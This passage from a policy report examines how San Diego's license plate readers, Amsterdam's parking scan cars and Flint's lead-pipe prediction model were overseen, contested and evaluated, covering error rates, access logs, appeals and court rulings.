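| Stolen vehicles recovered | 259 |
| Homicide cases helped | 9 of 28 |
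| Suspected violations of the use policy | 4 |
| Data breaches or unauthorised access | 0 |

The plate readers helped significantly in about one case for every 680 searches. Officers may search many times in one case, so this is not a failure rate, but it does show how often they searched drivers' movements for each success. Most of the successes seem to have involved stolen vehicles, whereas the police had reported survey results about violent crime and missing people.

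About 96% of the hotlist alerts were for stolen or lost plates. Before acting on an alert, officers must check the plate by eye and confirm its status in a national database. Police cited this rule in response to residents' concerns about misread plates, but did not give an error rate. If officers recorded the result of each check, the department could calculate the precision of its alerts with little extra work.

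Vehicle thefts fell by more than 21% in the year the city installed the cameras and by another 22% in 2025. Police admit they cannot prove the plate readers caused the decline. They also lack figures from before installation for measures such as the average time to solve a case. The impact report would have been a good place to record them.

Police also ran 474 searches for other California agencies and 57 for federal or out-of-state agencies. They stopped running federal and out-of-state searches in May 2025, after guidance from the California Department of Justice, but later ran one more for police in Arizona. Times of San Diego reports that state law prohibits agencies from sharing plate data outside California or with federal agencies. Yet the annual report lists only that later search as a suspected violation, not the 56 before it. A low violation count is therefore not very reassuring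 unless the auditor explains which rules it covers.

### What an access log can show

An access log records who used a system, when and why. San Diego's plate-reader log includes a case or event number for each search. In December 2025, Flock added an ID number for each officer and a menu for the type of offence. A sergeant checks the log every week for missing, outdated or suspiciously repeated case numbers and for access by outside agencies.

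These checks can catch careless entries, and found three invalid search reasons in 2025. They are less likely to catch an officer who enters a real case number to look up an ex-partner's car. To find such misuse, an auditor would have to sample searches at random and check whether each vehicle was connected to the case. Police planned to add offence types to the audit reports on the city's website. That would help outsiders spot unusual patterns, but they would still need the case files to judge a particular search.

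Oversight also depends on somebody reading the logs promptly. For a brief period from 29 December 2023, other California police agencies could access San Diego's plate data. The San Diego Police Department (2025) blamed an error by Flock and said it discovered the problem only after submitting its annual report. It told the board and council in June 2025, almost 18 months after the access began.

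The police log may be incomplete, even if someone reviews it carefully. Flock stores the data on Amazon's servers, and the board thought the log probably covered only activity within the department's own part of the system. The board saw no practical way for the city to confirm independently that nobody else had gained access. No one at the city appeared to be reading the outside security audits that Flock commissioned, one of which did not cover privacy.

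The board therefore asked for a written statement from Flock, at least once a year, that the company had followed the rules and had no breaches. Police included a statement on data security in their next annual report. Such a statement makes it easier to hold the company responsible if it is false, but the public still has to trust what the company says.

### Why cities left Flock's network

*Flock, l'entreprise de surveillance au cœur des controverses aux Etats-Unis* (Chatellier, 2026) reports that Flock has about 120,000 cameras and contracts with 7,000 US police agencies. Agencies can search data from other places, which is useful if a suspect drives to another state but also makes a city's residents depend on how other agencies behave.

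Santa Cruz, California, voted 6–1 to end its contract in January 2026, after reports that outside agencies had accessed local plate data on behalf of federal law enforcement, including immigration authorities (Santa Cruz Local, 2026). Lookout Santa Cruz reports that three council members argued the risk "cannot be adequately mitigated" with the current vendor and federal government. According to San José Spotlight, Mountain View's police chief disclosed that unauthorised agencies had searched the city's data for more than a year, and the council voted unanimously to end its contract.

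San José kept its cameras but voted in March to scale back parts of the programme (KTVU, *Flock surveillance cameras will stay in San Jose, but vote enacts revisions*, 2026). Limits on outside access do not stop misuse by a city's own officers. In September, San José police fired an officer for allegedly using Flock data to help a relative find a domestic violence victim (Kirkwood, *San Jose officer fired for using Flock cameras*, 2026).

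The San Diego Police Department reported that it gave other agencies no direct access to its plate readers, so they had to ask San Diego's staff to run each search. This is a safeguard, but it no longer applies once the staff pass on the result. In 2025, San Diego ran 55 searches for police in neighbouring El Cajon. Tamrat reports that El Cajon had refused the state attorney general's request to stop sharing plate data outside California. If El Cajon passed on any of San Diego's results, San Diego's log would not record it.

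Axios' *Scoop* (2026) notes that Flock has defended its data security. San Diego's police point to its encryption and outside audits. They also say they have never shared plate data for immigration enforcement, and that the system deletes most records after 30 days without anyone looking at them. Mayor Gloria credited the plate readers with more than 420 arrests since December 2023 and said four homicide cases in 2024 would have been unsolvable without them (Inside San Diego's *City Council to Hold Annual Review of Highly Effective License Plate Reader*). If his claims are even roughly right, the city gave up something valuable when it switched the readers off.

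### From a narrow vote to a shutdown

A majority of San Diego's council still supported the plate readers in June 2026. In October one supporter, Stephen Whitburn, changed his mind, saying that residents feared the cameras were helping the federal immigration crackdown. A council committee then voted to end the use of Flock. The full council still had to agree, and the mayor could veto the decision.

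On 12 November, *San Diego Police used Flock to surveil officers, domestic violence victim* (McWhinney, 2026) reported that police had used the plate readers to track the movements of an officer and a domestic violence victim during an internal investigation into a suspected sexual relationship between them. Council member Raul Campillo, another supporter and a former prosecutor, withdrew his support the same day and demanded an audit.

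The council president moved the annual review forward from December, and the mayor promised not to use his veto, according to PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026). On 16 November the council voted 7–0, with two members absent, to end the programme. By noon the next day, every officer except two administrators had lost access. Police will keep data they had already saved as evidence, and the city is working with Flock to delete the rest.

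Campillo still called the plate readers a proven tool against serious crime when he withdrew his support, and Whitburn objected to the fear they caused. Better accuracy or more arrests would probably not have changed either decision.

### Whether review prevents a change of purpose

If the ordinance had existed in 2016, the city would have had to disclose the cameras in the first street lights before using them. Police might still have gained access to the footage, but probably only after a public debate.

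Review before deployment worked less well for the second network. Under the impact report, police were to use the lights only after a qualifying crime. They later used them to track an officer and a victim in an internal investigation, which does not obviously meet that condition. The public learned of this use from a news story, so the review did not reliably keep the public informed either.

The yearly vote was more useful because it gave the council a routine way to reconsider, although the power to stop a system is of little use until enough council members want to use it. Police used the first network for about two years before the mayor switched it off. The council ended the second four days after the news story, although opposition had been growing for years and the committee had already voted against it. The board had advised against the plate readers in 2023 and 2025, but the council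 kept them both times.

Technical limits are harder to get around than promises about use. Nobody can repurpose video that the system has deleted, or footage of a window that it never recorded. But the new lights also contained audio sensors, which police promised not to activate. A city that does not intend to record sound would be safer buying lights without them.

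## Amsterdam: camera cars, public registers and the right to contest

San Diego's ordinance let the council stop a whole system, but a driver fined because a camera car missed the disabled parking card behind the windscreen needs somebody to review the case and cancel the fine. Dutch cities handle hundreds of thousands of such disputes a year, so their "scan cars" provide unusually good evidence on contestability. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Inzet van scanauto's voor parkeerhandhaving* (2026), a study by the Dutch data protection authority, estimates that more than 10% of scan-car fines are wrong. Amsterdam has used the cars since 2012, so they are a routine service there rather than a pilot.

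### From a number plate to a fine

Amsterdam's camera cars monitor more than 190,000 parking spaces, according to *Tax enforcement*, the city's public description of the system in the Algorithm Register. As an officer drives past, the cameras photograph each parked car and its surroundings. Software finds the number plate, reads it, and blurs bystanders and other plates. The system then looks up the number in the National Parking Register, a database of permits and payments.

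If the car has a permit or the driver has paid, the city deletes the plate data within 48 hours. If not, the driver has five minutes to pay (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023, *Contestable Camera Cars*). An employee of the company that runs the system for the city then uses four photographs to check that the software read the plate correctly and to look for exceptions, such as a driver who is unloading or waiting at a traffic light. In case of doubt, an inspector goes to the spot by motor scooter. Otherwise the city's tax office finds the owner's address and sends a fine, which in Dutch cities is usually about €80.

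Human checks vary between cities. Of the nine cities the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens surveyed, two always send an officer to the car before issuing a fine. The other seven start from photographs, and some of them never send anyone. The authority cites the Amsterdam broadcaster AT5, which reported that reviewers judge dozens of images a minute. At 24 images a minute, a case with four photographs would get ten seconds.

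Camera cars can also produce street-maintenance reports. Amsterdam has piloted software that detects rubbish on the street, partly because affluent neighbourhoods report more of it and so get better service. Such software marks the rubbish in each image, records its location and adds it to a map that shows collection crews where to go first. A person can check the images before a crew leaves, which matters because the software might mark a homeless person's belongings as rubbish, as in San José.

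Giving scan cars new tasks can create new risks. One Dutch city wanted its cars to find broken street lights, which would have required upward-facing cameras that might have filmed people in their flats.

### What the register tells residents

An algorithm register is a public database that describes the algorithms a government uses. Amsterdam and Helsinki published the first city registers in September 2020, and a national Dutch register followed in 2022, according to *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026).

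Amsterdam's register entry for scan cars explains their purpose, the data they collect, how the software works and when a person steps in. It also lists the city's impact assessments and tells drivers how to object. This information could correct some misunderstandings. City staff told Alfrink and colleagues that residents had wrongly believed the cars recorded what people in the street looked like.

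The Algorithm Register entry is less useful for finding out how often the system goes wrong. It gives no error rate and no number of fines or objections, and its "considerations" field is empty. It describes the system as low risk and lists a misread plate as the main danger, but the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that the software generally reads plates accurately and that many wrong fines result from things the photographs don't show. The entry also doesn't mention the search for stolen vehicles that Alfrink and colleagues described in 2023. Either the city has stopped using the cars for this or the entry is incomplete.

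The national register is meant for citizens, their advocates, journalists and supervisory bodies, who need different things from it. For *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues asked four people from ombudsman's offices and civil society groups, and two city employees, to map a welfare tool using its entry in a Dutch city's register. One ombudsman employee said the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power". The entry listed two risk assessments the city had carried out, but not their findings. The researchers obtained one assessment and learned that the city did not track errors, which it described as "so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

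The study had few participants, none of them welfare claimants, and the tool it examined had no cameras. But the study's criticisms also apply to the scan-car entry, which lists assessments but leaves out error rates. Dutch oversight bodies and watchdogs also found the information in registers of limited use, according to research by Nieuwenhuizen that Peljto and colleagues summarise. Only 5% of entries included a fundamental rights assessment, and more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing.

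Registers seem to help the organisations that fill them in. Nieuwenhuizen (2025), in *Algorithm Registers*, calls them a "meaningful box-ticking exercise", because registering a system makes officials consider its legal basis and risks. Residents may benefit indirectly if officials then fix a problem, but there is little evidence that registers help residents directly, for example in winning an objection.

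In December 2025, five of the nine cities that the data protection authority had surveyed still had no public register entry for their scan cars, a year after the authority had written to them about the cars. The government hoped to reach 1,600 published descriptions in 2026, according to NL Digital Government. A better target would also count how many entries include error rates.

### Explaining the system and explaining one fine

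A register explains how a system normally works. Somebody who wants to dispute a fine needs to know what happened in their own case.

Gemeente.nu's *Vergunninghouder moet zelf juiste kenteken activeren* (2026) reports on a Zwolle resident who owned two cars and had a parking permit, but received fines of €81 on two consecutive days. A court held that permit holders must activate the right number plate themselves. A notice saying that the permit was not active for that car would have told the owner what was wrong, unlike a general description of number-plate recognition, and might have prevented the second fine if it had arrived the same day.

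The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests that a fine should state:

- that the city used scanning and number-plate recognition
- where and when the car was scanned
- how the city established that nobody had paid
- what part a person played in the decision
- a summary of the reason for the fine

It also considers access to the photographs essential. In January 2025, none of the nine cities mentioned the scan car in its fines, and only one told people that they could see the photographs. (In two of the others, officers issued the fines in person.) If software misreads a dented plate, the city could fine someone for parking in a street they have never visited. That person would struggle to guess why if they didn't know that a camera was involved.

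Alfrink and colleagues also distinguish an explanation from a justification. "Our register showed no payment at 2.03 p.m." explains a fine. More detail about the software would not settle whether a driver should pay €80 after carrying a washing machine indoors for five minutes, because that is a question about the rule. A fair appeal has to let drivers challenge both the explanation and the justification.

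### Why appeals miss many of the errors

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens scaled up the figures from its nine cities to estimate annual totals for the country:

| | Estimated number per year |
|---|---|
| Scans | 250–375 million |
| Fines | 3–5 million |
| Objections | 500,000–750,000 |
| Objections upheld | 300,000–450,000 |

Drivers therefore contest roughly one fine in six and win about 60% of the time. These totals are rough because the authority scaled them by population, and cities differ greatly in how often they fine people. The annual number of fines equalled 55% and 80% of the population in the two largest cities it surveyed, and between 5% and about 40% in five medium-sized cities.

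The magazine Linda reports figures that the broadcaster NOS obtained from four cities. Amsterdam upheld 66% of objections, Utrecht and Rotterdam 75%, and The Hague 37%. The Hague's rate may be lower because the city judges objections more strictly or because more people with weak cases object there, so the lower rate does not show that its fines are more accurate.

None of these percentages shows how many fines are wrong, because most people never object. Some do not know that they can, and others decide that €80 is not worth the trouble. The table below takes 1,000 fines, of which drivers contest 160 and the city cancels 95. It shows how the total number of wrong fines depends on the 840 that nobody contested:

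| Share of uncontested fines that are wrong | Wrong fines nobody contested | All wrong fines | Share of all fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 95 | 10% |
| 5% | 42 | 137 | 14% |
| 10% | 84 | 179 | 18% |
| 20% | 168 | 263 | 26% |

The authority's example assumes that every 1,000 scans lead to 11 fines, of which one is cancelled on appeal and another is wrong but uncontested. Two of the 11 fines are therefore wrong, or 18%, although the authority gives the figure as 15%. Yet only 0.2% of scans lead to a wrong fine, a contrast also seen with London's facial recognition. The authority recommends that cities measure the share of fines that are wrong, known as the false discovery rate, which is 100% minus precision.

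A city could estimate this by investigating a random sample of uncontested fines. If 40 out of 400 turned out to be wrong, the true share would probably be between 7% and 13%. Reviewers could not rely on the photographs alone, which may have misled the first reviewer. They would also have to ask the drivers what happened, and some drivers would have an incentive to make up an excuse.

Appeal figures can also overstate errors. Some cities count fines cancelled for other reasons as successful objections, perhaps including leniency towards a driver who made an honest mistake. The 10% is therefore not a strict minimum, though errors that nobody contested probably outweigh this effect.

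It is also unclear whether scan cars are less accurate than officers on foot. The authority concludes that the cars have sharply increased the share of fines that are wrong, but it says earlier in the study that the cities' data were too incomplete to compare the two. The number of wrong fines has very likely risen, because the cars check far more vehicles.

### Disabled drivers, deliveries and stacks of fines

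The Dutch disabled parking card is a paper card that belongs to a person and is not normally linked to a number plate. The driver puts it behind the windscreen, where an officer on foot can look for it. The camera angle may hide it from someone reviewing photographs, and the database may show only that nobody has paid. Cards can also expire while their holders wait for a medical reassessment.

Since 2024, an app has let holders of a disabled parking card link it to up to three number plates and look up local rules. This should prevent some wrong fines, but using the app requires a digital identity and either some computer skills or help from the city. The rules also differ between cities. Gemeente.nu's *Minister ziet geen aanleiding voor landelijke uniformering gehandicaptenparkeerkaart* (2026) reports that Minister Sterk accepted that these differences could burden card holders but saw no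 reason for national rules.

People who are loading or unloading face a similar problem. An officer on foot can see someone come back for another box, while a photograph may show only a parked van. Both groups may have to prove repeatedly that they did nothing wrong, even if they win every time.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says that card holders often encounter these problems, but it does not count the wrong fines they or delivery drivers receive. Cities could start by recording the grounds for each successful objection. These records would still miss people who find it hard to object, including many of the estimated 2.5 million people in the Netherlands with low literacy. They may therefore undercount wrong fines most among the people least able to afford them.

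One mistake can also cause several fines. An officer on foot used to leave a ticket on the windscreen, but a scan-car fine arrives days later, and the car may have been scanned several times by then. In one case, a driver reported a new number plate and the city failed to save it properly. The driver received nine wrong fines and a wheel clamp, and had to object to each fine.

Seven of the nine cities required people to pay while they waited for a decision on their objection, although a few have since changed this. Some allowed only 14 days for payment, the minimum under a 1990 tax law. When members of parliament debated that law, they assumed such bills would go mainly to businesses. One large city can clamp a car with more than five unpaid fines. The owner must then pay the fines and €158 for the clamp within 24 hours, or the city tows the car for another €461. Six fines could therefore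 cost about €1,100.

Some cities limit the harm from repeated fines with a "circuit breaker", a rule that stops or flags further fines. One city issues a driver at most three fines in two weeks before investigating. Another allows five a day, so a driver could get 15 in three days, probably before the first letter arrived. Some parking companies can also check the payment records again at night, in case the database was out of date when the car was scanned.

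### A film about a contestable camera car

Alfrink and colleagues wanted to know what a camera car would look like if residents could challenge it more easily. They made a two-minute film about an imagined system for finding rubbish, inspired by Amsterdam's pilot. In the film, people avoid streets because they feel watched, the software mistakes other objects for rubbish, and rubbish piles up because the software's predictions become outdated.

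Residents then read an explanation of the system, contact the city, discuss their concerns with an official, and agree on a response. The city labels the cars with their purpose, discards personal data, has a person check the images, and updates the model.

The researchers showed the film to 17 Amsterdam civil servants between May and September 2022 and interviewed each of them, usually for 30 to 45 minutes. They grouped the obstacles that came up into 13 types under three themes.

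One theme was residents' ability to take part. People may not know that software contributed to a decision, and technical measures can mislead even city staff. One interviewee described colleagues treating an "intersection over union" score of 0.8 as 80% accuracy. The score measures how closely the area the software marks in an image overlaps with the real object, not how much of the rubbish it finds. Several interviewees worried that if the city changed its software after every complaint, the confident and well-connected residents who complain most could gain even more influence.

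The second theme was democratic control. Some complaints are really about policy, so a software developer cannot resolve them. Politicians are accountable for the policy but may not understand the system well enough to debate it.

The third was the city's own capacity. Departments pass complaints to one another, and staff lack the time to discuss each one. City staff who review the software's output can report faults directly to developers, but residents can't. Contracts with suppliers typically last three years, so the city may have to wait for the next contract to demand a change. One interviewee said moving a successful pilot into daily use can take three to five years. The researchers add that Amsterdam examines its pilots more closely than the systems it uses every day.

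The study tested a design idea, and nobody used the imagined system to contest anything, so it cannot show whether a working appeals process would correct more errors or be fairer. The researchers interviewed no residents, and ten of the 17 civil servants worked in innovation and research. The study is more useful as a list of practical problems that a city should expect.

### What a usable appeal needs

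Notice of a fine has to reach drivers soon enough for them to fix the problem before the next one. According to NOS, people who receive parking fines only through the government's digital mailbox are twice as likely to get a payment reminder. The national ombudsman wants cities to send every fine by post.

Drivers should be able to see the photographs before deciding whether to object. Amsterdam does this well by showing pictures of the plate and the surroundings on its website and giving drivers six weeks to object. Because a photograph can leave out something important, the city should also accept other evidence, such as a delivery note or a copy of a disabled parking card.

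The reason for the fine should be specific enough to answer. A delivery driver can work out what to prove from "No payment found, and no sign of unloading in the photographs," but not from "Parking tax not paid."

The appeal also needs a human reviewer with the authority to reverse the result, preferably someone who did not issue the fine. Six of the nine cities surveyed by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens outsourced the handling of objections, and sometimes one company both issues the fines and judges the objections. The city remains legally responsible and drivers can go to court, but going to court takes a lot of effort when only €80 is at stake. The reviewer should be able to suspend payment and cancel every fine that resulted from the same mistake.

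Repeated appeals should lead to a change in the system. The authority found that some errors had recurred for years despite objections. A city could record the cause of each successful objection and set a threshold for action. If ten drivers in a month win objections about the same loading bay, staff would have to inspect it, correct the instructions to reviewers and check other fines issued there. The city could also refund wrongly fined drivers who never objected, so that those who complain aren't the only ones to benefit. Alfrink and colleagues recommend that both developers and policymakers monitor appeals, since the cause of an error may be a rule rather than the software.

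City councils will probably have to insist on these changes themselves. In April 2026, Schilder asked ministers whether an estimated half a million wrong fines a year pointed to a structural problem (*Vragen van het lid Schilder (Groep Markuszower)*, 2026). Minister Heerma declined to criticise cities over their parking policies, which he considered their own responsibility, according to Gemeente.nu's *(Onterechte) parkeerboetes door scanauto’s zijn primair verantwoordelijkheid van gemeenten* (2026). The data protection authority advises councillors to ask for audit results, but only one of the nine cities reported both an internal and an external audit of its scan cars.

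## Flint: predicting which homes have lead pipes

In Flint, Michigan, a household with a lead pipe could wait years without learning that a model had wrongly rated its home as low-risk and left it near the end of the queue. A Dutch driver who is wrongly fined for parking, by contrast, receives a letter about the fine.

Flint's system made its predictions from property records and earlier inspection results. It had no continuous sensors, but it is one of the best-documented cases of a public works programme using predictions to decide whom to serve first. The city also stopped using the model for a year and then resumed, which gives some evidence of how much difference the model made.

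In April 2014 a state-appointed manager switched Flint's water supply to the Flint River without proper corrosion control, and lead leached from the pipes into the drinking water. The state and federal governments later provided more than $125 million to replace service lines, which connect each home to the water main, but nobody knew which homes had lead pipes.

### Choosing where to dig

The city had over 100,000 handwritten cards and a set of old maps, but they were unreliable. Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues (2018), in *ActiveRemediation*, list 1,489 homes whose records said copper and whose pipes crews had since checked. About a quarter had lead or galvanized steel in at least part of the line. (The city replaced galvanized lines too, and the counts of lead lines given here include them.)

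The researchers began working with the city's replacement team in the summer of 2016. Their method repeats four steps:

1. A model estimates the probability that each home has lead, using its age, value and location, the old records, water tests and every inspection so far. Where crews have dug few homes in a voting precinct, a second statistical layer pulls that precinct's estimate towards the city average.
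2. Crews inspect a batch of homes with a hydrovac, a truck that loosens soil with a water jet and sucks it out of a small hole. This costs about $250. The algorithm favours homes whose result would teach the model most, which in tests were those with a probability near 70%.
3. Other crews go to the homes with the highest probabilities and replace the lines, at about $5,000 each. If they find copper instead, the city still pays about $2,500.
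4. The results go back into the model.

The second step was needed because the first crews had dug only where they expected lead. In autumn 2016 they found it at 165 of 171 homes. A model trained on those homes alone would predict lead almost everywhere. The researchers relied partly on those early digs when they estimated that Flint needed between 20,600 and 37,100 replacements. The city eventually made about 11,600. Flint's many empty homes explain some of the gap, but the estimate was still much too high.

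### The 98% hit rate came from a simulation

The hit rate is the share of digs that find a line needing replacement, a form of precision. Up to September 2017, crews had a hit rate of 81% on replacement visits. Abernethy and colleagues then simulated the programme on 6,505 homes whose pipes crews had already identified, letting the algorithm choose the order, and got a hit rate of 98%. In the simulation, the average cost of a successful replacement, including inspections and wasted digs, fell from $5,818 to $5,196. Over the 18,000 replacements the city then planned, that would save about $11 million, enough to replace the lines of roughly 2,100 more homes.

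The city never achieved those results. Abernethy and colleagues say that their model had less influence on which homes got replacements than on which got inspections, because replacements involved more politics and logistics. The simulated homes were also unusually likely to have lead, and the simulation ignored the time crews lose moving around the city. A second simulation, of a whole city, gave similar results, but another model had supplied the pipe materials it treated as true. If Flint had saved the same amount per home on the 11,600 replacements it made, it would have saved about $7 million.

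### A year without the model

At the end of 2017, Flint gave AECOM, a large engineering firm, a $5 million contract to speed up the work, but the firm did not use the model's predictions. Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019) reports that the previous team's contract had ended before AECOM signed its own. Eric Schwartz, one of the model's creators, sent five emails that nobody answered. AECOM's project manager, Alan Wong, said his company had only a "heat map" of the city, while Schwartz said his team had offered a score for every address.

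| Period | Homes dug | Lead lines found | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the end of 2017, mostly following the model | 8,833 | 6,228 | 71% |
| 2018, to mid-December, without the model | 10,531 | 1,567 | 15% |
| Mid-December 2018 to October 2020, the model's priority list first | about 6,740 | about 1,940 | about 29% |

The last row is approximate because it comes from subtracting the earlier counts from the totals in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Fourth Motion to Enforce Settlement Agreement* (2020). *Getting the Lead Out* (Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz, 2020) reports that in 2019 the hit rate nearly returned to its earlier level. The overall rate of 29% is probably lower because the city also had to dig at homes that were not on the priority list.

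The drop from 71% to 15% overstates the effect of abandoning the model. The first team had worked where lead was most common, so any successor would have found less. Mayor Karen Weaver also told AECOM to work in every ward and to dig at every house on selected blocks, which would have lowered the hit rate even if the firm had used the model to pick the blocks.

But many homes still had lead pipes. From January to August 2018, AECOM dug at 163 homes in the Fifth Ward, where the model predicted the most remaining lead, and found it at 156. In the Second Ward, it dug at 1,220 homes and found lead at 46. Water Online (2019) reports that a statistical analysis submitted to the court concluded that the 2018 method did worse than picking homes at random.

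Webb and colleagues give a formula for what this costs. By then contractors received $5,000 for a replacement and $3,000 for a dig that found copper, so if *r* is the hit rate:

Cost per replaced line = $5,000 + $3,000 × (1/*r* − 1)

At a hit rate of 70%, each replacement costs about $6,300. At 15%, crews dig up between five and six copper lines for every lead one, and the cost per replacement rises to $22,000. The actual cost in 2018 was probably lower, because AECOM used the cheaper hydrovacs for part of the year.

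The people who made this comparison had an interest in the result. Abernethy and Schwartz built the model, and the work in Flint led to BlueConduit, a company that sells such predictions to utilities. However, the excavation counts came from records that a lawsuit forced the city to make public. The company's current claim that its customers have hit rates above 90%, which the University of Michigan's *Getting the Lead Out* repeats, calls for more caution. A utility can get a high hit rate by digging only at the most obvious homes, and the figure does not show how many lead lines the utility missed.

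### What a 10% chance should mean

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match what people later find. Of 100 homes that it gives a 10% probability of having lead pipes, about 10 should have them. A model can rank homes correctly and still be poorly calibrated, since doubling every probability would not change the order. A correct ranking is enough for deciding where a crew should dig next, but a family deciding whether to buy a water filter needs an accurate probability.

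Abernethy and colleagues reported good calibration, but they had tested it on homes from the same lead-heavy group that the model had learned from. By digging where the model predicted little lead, AECOM unintentionally provided a harder test. The table uses results that Webb and colleagues published for the five precincts with the most digs in 2018 and for Precinct 28, the only one of the five highest-risk precincts where crews dug at more than ten homes:

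| Voting precinct | Homes dug in 2018 | Predicted share with lead | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 267 | 5% | 0% |
| 8 | 417 | 14% | 0% |
| 10 | 346 | 20% | 3% |
| 9 | 217 | 23% | 5% |
| 48 | 318 | 35% | 35% |
| 28 | 58 | 84% | 100% |

The model ranked the precincts fairly well, but when it gave a low probability of lead, that probability was still too high. In the first five precincts it predicted about 300 lead lines and crews found about 130. In Precinct 28 it predicted fewer lead lines than crews found. The comparison is imperfect because crews did not choose homes at random within each precinct, and hydrovacs missed some lead in 2018. Still, the city could have used these results to correct the probabilities before showing them to residents.

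The citywide forecast seems to have been more accurate. In a court filing reported in January 2019, Schwartz estimated that between 4,964 and 6,119 homes still had hazardous lines. Since mid-December 2018, the city has replaced about 3,800 such lines and disconnected another 1,380 lines from the water system. Michigan Public's *End of the Line* (2026) describes the disconnected lines as lead. If they all were, the total is about 5,200, within Schwartz's range, but if many were copper, his estimate was too high.

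A household told "probably not lead" also needs to know how often that answer is wrong. In their main test, Abernethy and colleagues classed 81% of homes as hazardous and the rest as safe. The model missed 3% of the homes with lead and wrongly flagged 27% of those without it. These two rates are reversed in the paper, but only this reading fits its other results. About one in eight of the homes classed as safe therefore had lead.

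Like the precision of gunshot alerts, the proportion of "safe" homes that have lead pipes depends on the base rate. About 77% of the test homes had lead pipes. With the same error rates in a city where 40% of homes have them, only about one in 40 "safe" homes would have lead pipes.

### Why officials wanted to check every home

Residents told the city, "You did my neighbor's house and you didn't do mine," according to Weaver, quoted in Route Fifty. A low probability of lead pipes was a poor explanation for people whose street the crews had just left. Wong said that people would not accept being told to trust a computer model, and that the administration did not want to explain to council members why their districts were getting no work.

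Political convenience was part of this, but residents had good reasons for mistrust. Officials had dismissed their complaints about the water, and the city's records were often wrong. Even hydrovacs could miss lead, because they dig only a small hole. When crews discovered this in mid-2018, Weaver ordered full excavations, saying residents deserved a "100 percent guarantee".

Fairness was another reason to follow the model. Digging at a home with copper pipes reassures one family but makes a family with lead pipes wait longer. Pastor Allen Overton of Concerned Pastors for Social Action, a community group that had sued the city, said that the number of lead pipes removed mattered, not the number of holes dug. The state threatened to suspend payments to Flint because the city had stopped prioritizing homes where it expected lead.

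Much of the conflict disappears if the model decides only the order of the work. Every home gets an inspection, but those most likely to have lead pipes get it first. This is easier when there is enough money to reach everyone. If there isn't, as is often the case when charities use predictions to allocate cash aid, people with low scores may get nothing.

Checking every home gets expensive towards the end, when the remaining homes are unlikely to have lead lines. By the formula above, finding each lead line among homes with a 5% chance of having one costs $62,000. Flint's crews dug at roughly 31,930 addresses and found copper lines at 18,950 of them, according to the City of Flint's *Flint Reaches Historic Milestone*. At $3,000 each, those 18,950 digs would have cost about $57 million, though the true figure is lower because some were hydrovac inspections.

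### The court lets the model set only the order

Concerned Pastors and the other plaintiffs, including the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, had settled with the city and state in March 2017. The settlement required Flint to replace lead lines at no cost to residents. In February 2019 the parties agreed to bring back the model. NRDC's *Flint Safe Water Case Update* says that the city had to dig first at up to 5,200 addresses with the highest predicted probabilities, with limited exceptions, and report its progress every month.

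The following year the city wanted to skip digging at almost all of the 180 homes in two neighbourhoods, University Park and Smith Village. It considered them low risk because its records suggested they were built in the 1990s or later. The plaintiffs, who had fought to bring back the model, argued that no prediction could replace digging.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan agreed with them in October 2020. The records often covered only half of a service line or showed what contractors had planned rather than what they installed. Crews had already dug at eight homes in the two neighbourhoods and found lead at three. The model predicted lead at 48 of the 180. That may have been too many, given its record in low-risk precincts, but the decision did not depend on the number, because the court held that evidence about likelihood "addresses only the question of priority".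 Only residents, not the city, could refuse a dig.

A correct ranking did not get the work done on time either. Flint had promised to finish by March 2020, but in March 2024 the judge held the city in civil contempt for missing court deadlines. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting in Part Plaintiffs’ Motion for Contempt* describes how the city had wrongly told contractors not to contact eligible homes without active water accounts. At one point the city found 673 addresses that it had left off its list for this kind of reason, which a better model would not have fixed.

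The plaintiffs went back to court six times, according to NRDC's *Concerned Pastors for Social Action v. Khouri*. The state took over the remaining work and, in 2025, finished what the settlement required. Michigan Public (2025) reported that about 2,500 households had by then refused a dig or not responded. Crews removed the last known active lead line on 31 July 2026, and the State of Michigan (2026) puts the total cost of the effort at roughly $140 million. The city disconnected properties whose owners refused access or could not be found.

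Some of the households that waited longest were not low-risk. After October 2020, Flint replaced about 1,860 lines, at nearly a third of the addresses where it dug. Some of the delay occurred because owners had not given permission, so a city that wants to reach the people at greatest risk may need to put as much effort into knocking on doors as into prediction.

### "Non-lead" under the federal rules

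WPLG's *The push to remove lead pipes is on* (2026) reports that thousands of US water systems still do not know where their lead pipes are. Federal rules require each system to keep an inventory that classifies every service line as lead, galvanized requiring replacement, non-lead or unknown. Most systems have until the end of 2037 to identify the unknown lines.

In a 2025 flyer, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2025) presented predictive models as a complementary tool for setting priorities, much as the Flint court saw them. EPA's *LCRI Service Line Inventories* (2026), guidance published in August, goes further by encouraging utilities to use models, including AI, to decide what an unknown line is made of. If the regulator, usually the state, approves, a utility can classify a line as non-lead without anyone looking at that pipe. EPA finalized the guidance despite objections from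 environmental groups, according to Willson (2026).

In the simplest model in the guidance, a utility inspects a random sample of its lines of unknown material. If it finds no lead, it may be able to class the rest as non-lead. Suppose it has 2,000 unknown lines, inspects 60 and finds no lead. The true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 5%, or roughly 100 homes. A larger sample would narrow this range, and regulators decide how much uncertainty to accept.

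The rules also require utilities to visually inspect a sample of the lines they have classed as non-lead using a model or certain kinds of records. BlueConduit says that the sample must be large enough for 95% confidence, or at least 20% of the non-lead lines in smaller systems, and that utilities have until 2034. Utilities that did equally strict inspections while building their model can apply for a waiver. These checks test the inventory as a whole, so they could miss a few lead lines in an otherwise lead-free district.

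The rules are weaker on what utilities must tell households. An earlier EPA document on the paperwork the rules require mentions public education for people whose line is lead, galvanized requiring replacement or unknown, but not for people with non-lead lines. A household could therefore stop getting warnings when a model changes its line's label from "unknown" to "non-lead". The main text of the August guidance explains how a utility should justify that change to its regulator, but does not ask the utility to tell the household that the new label is a prediction.

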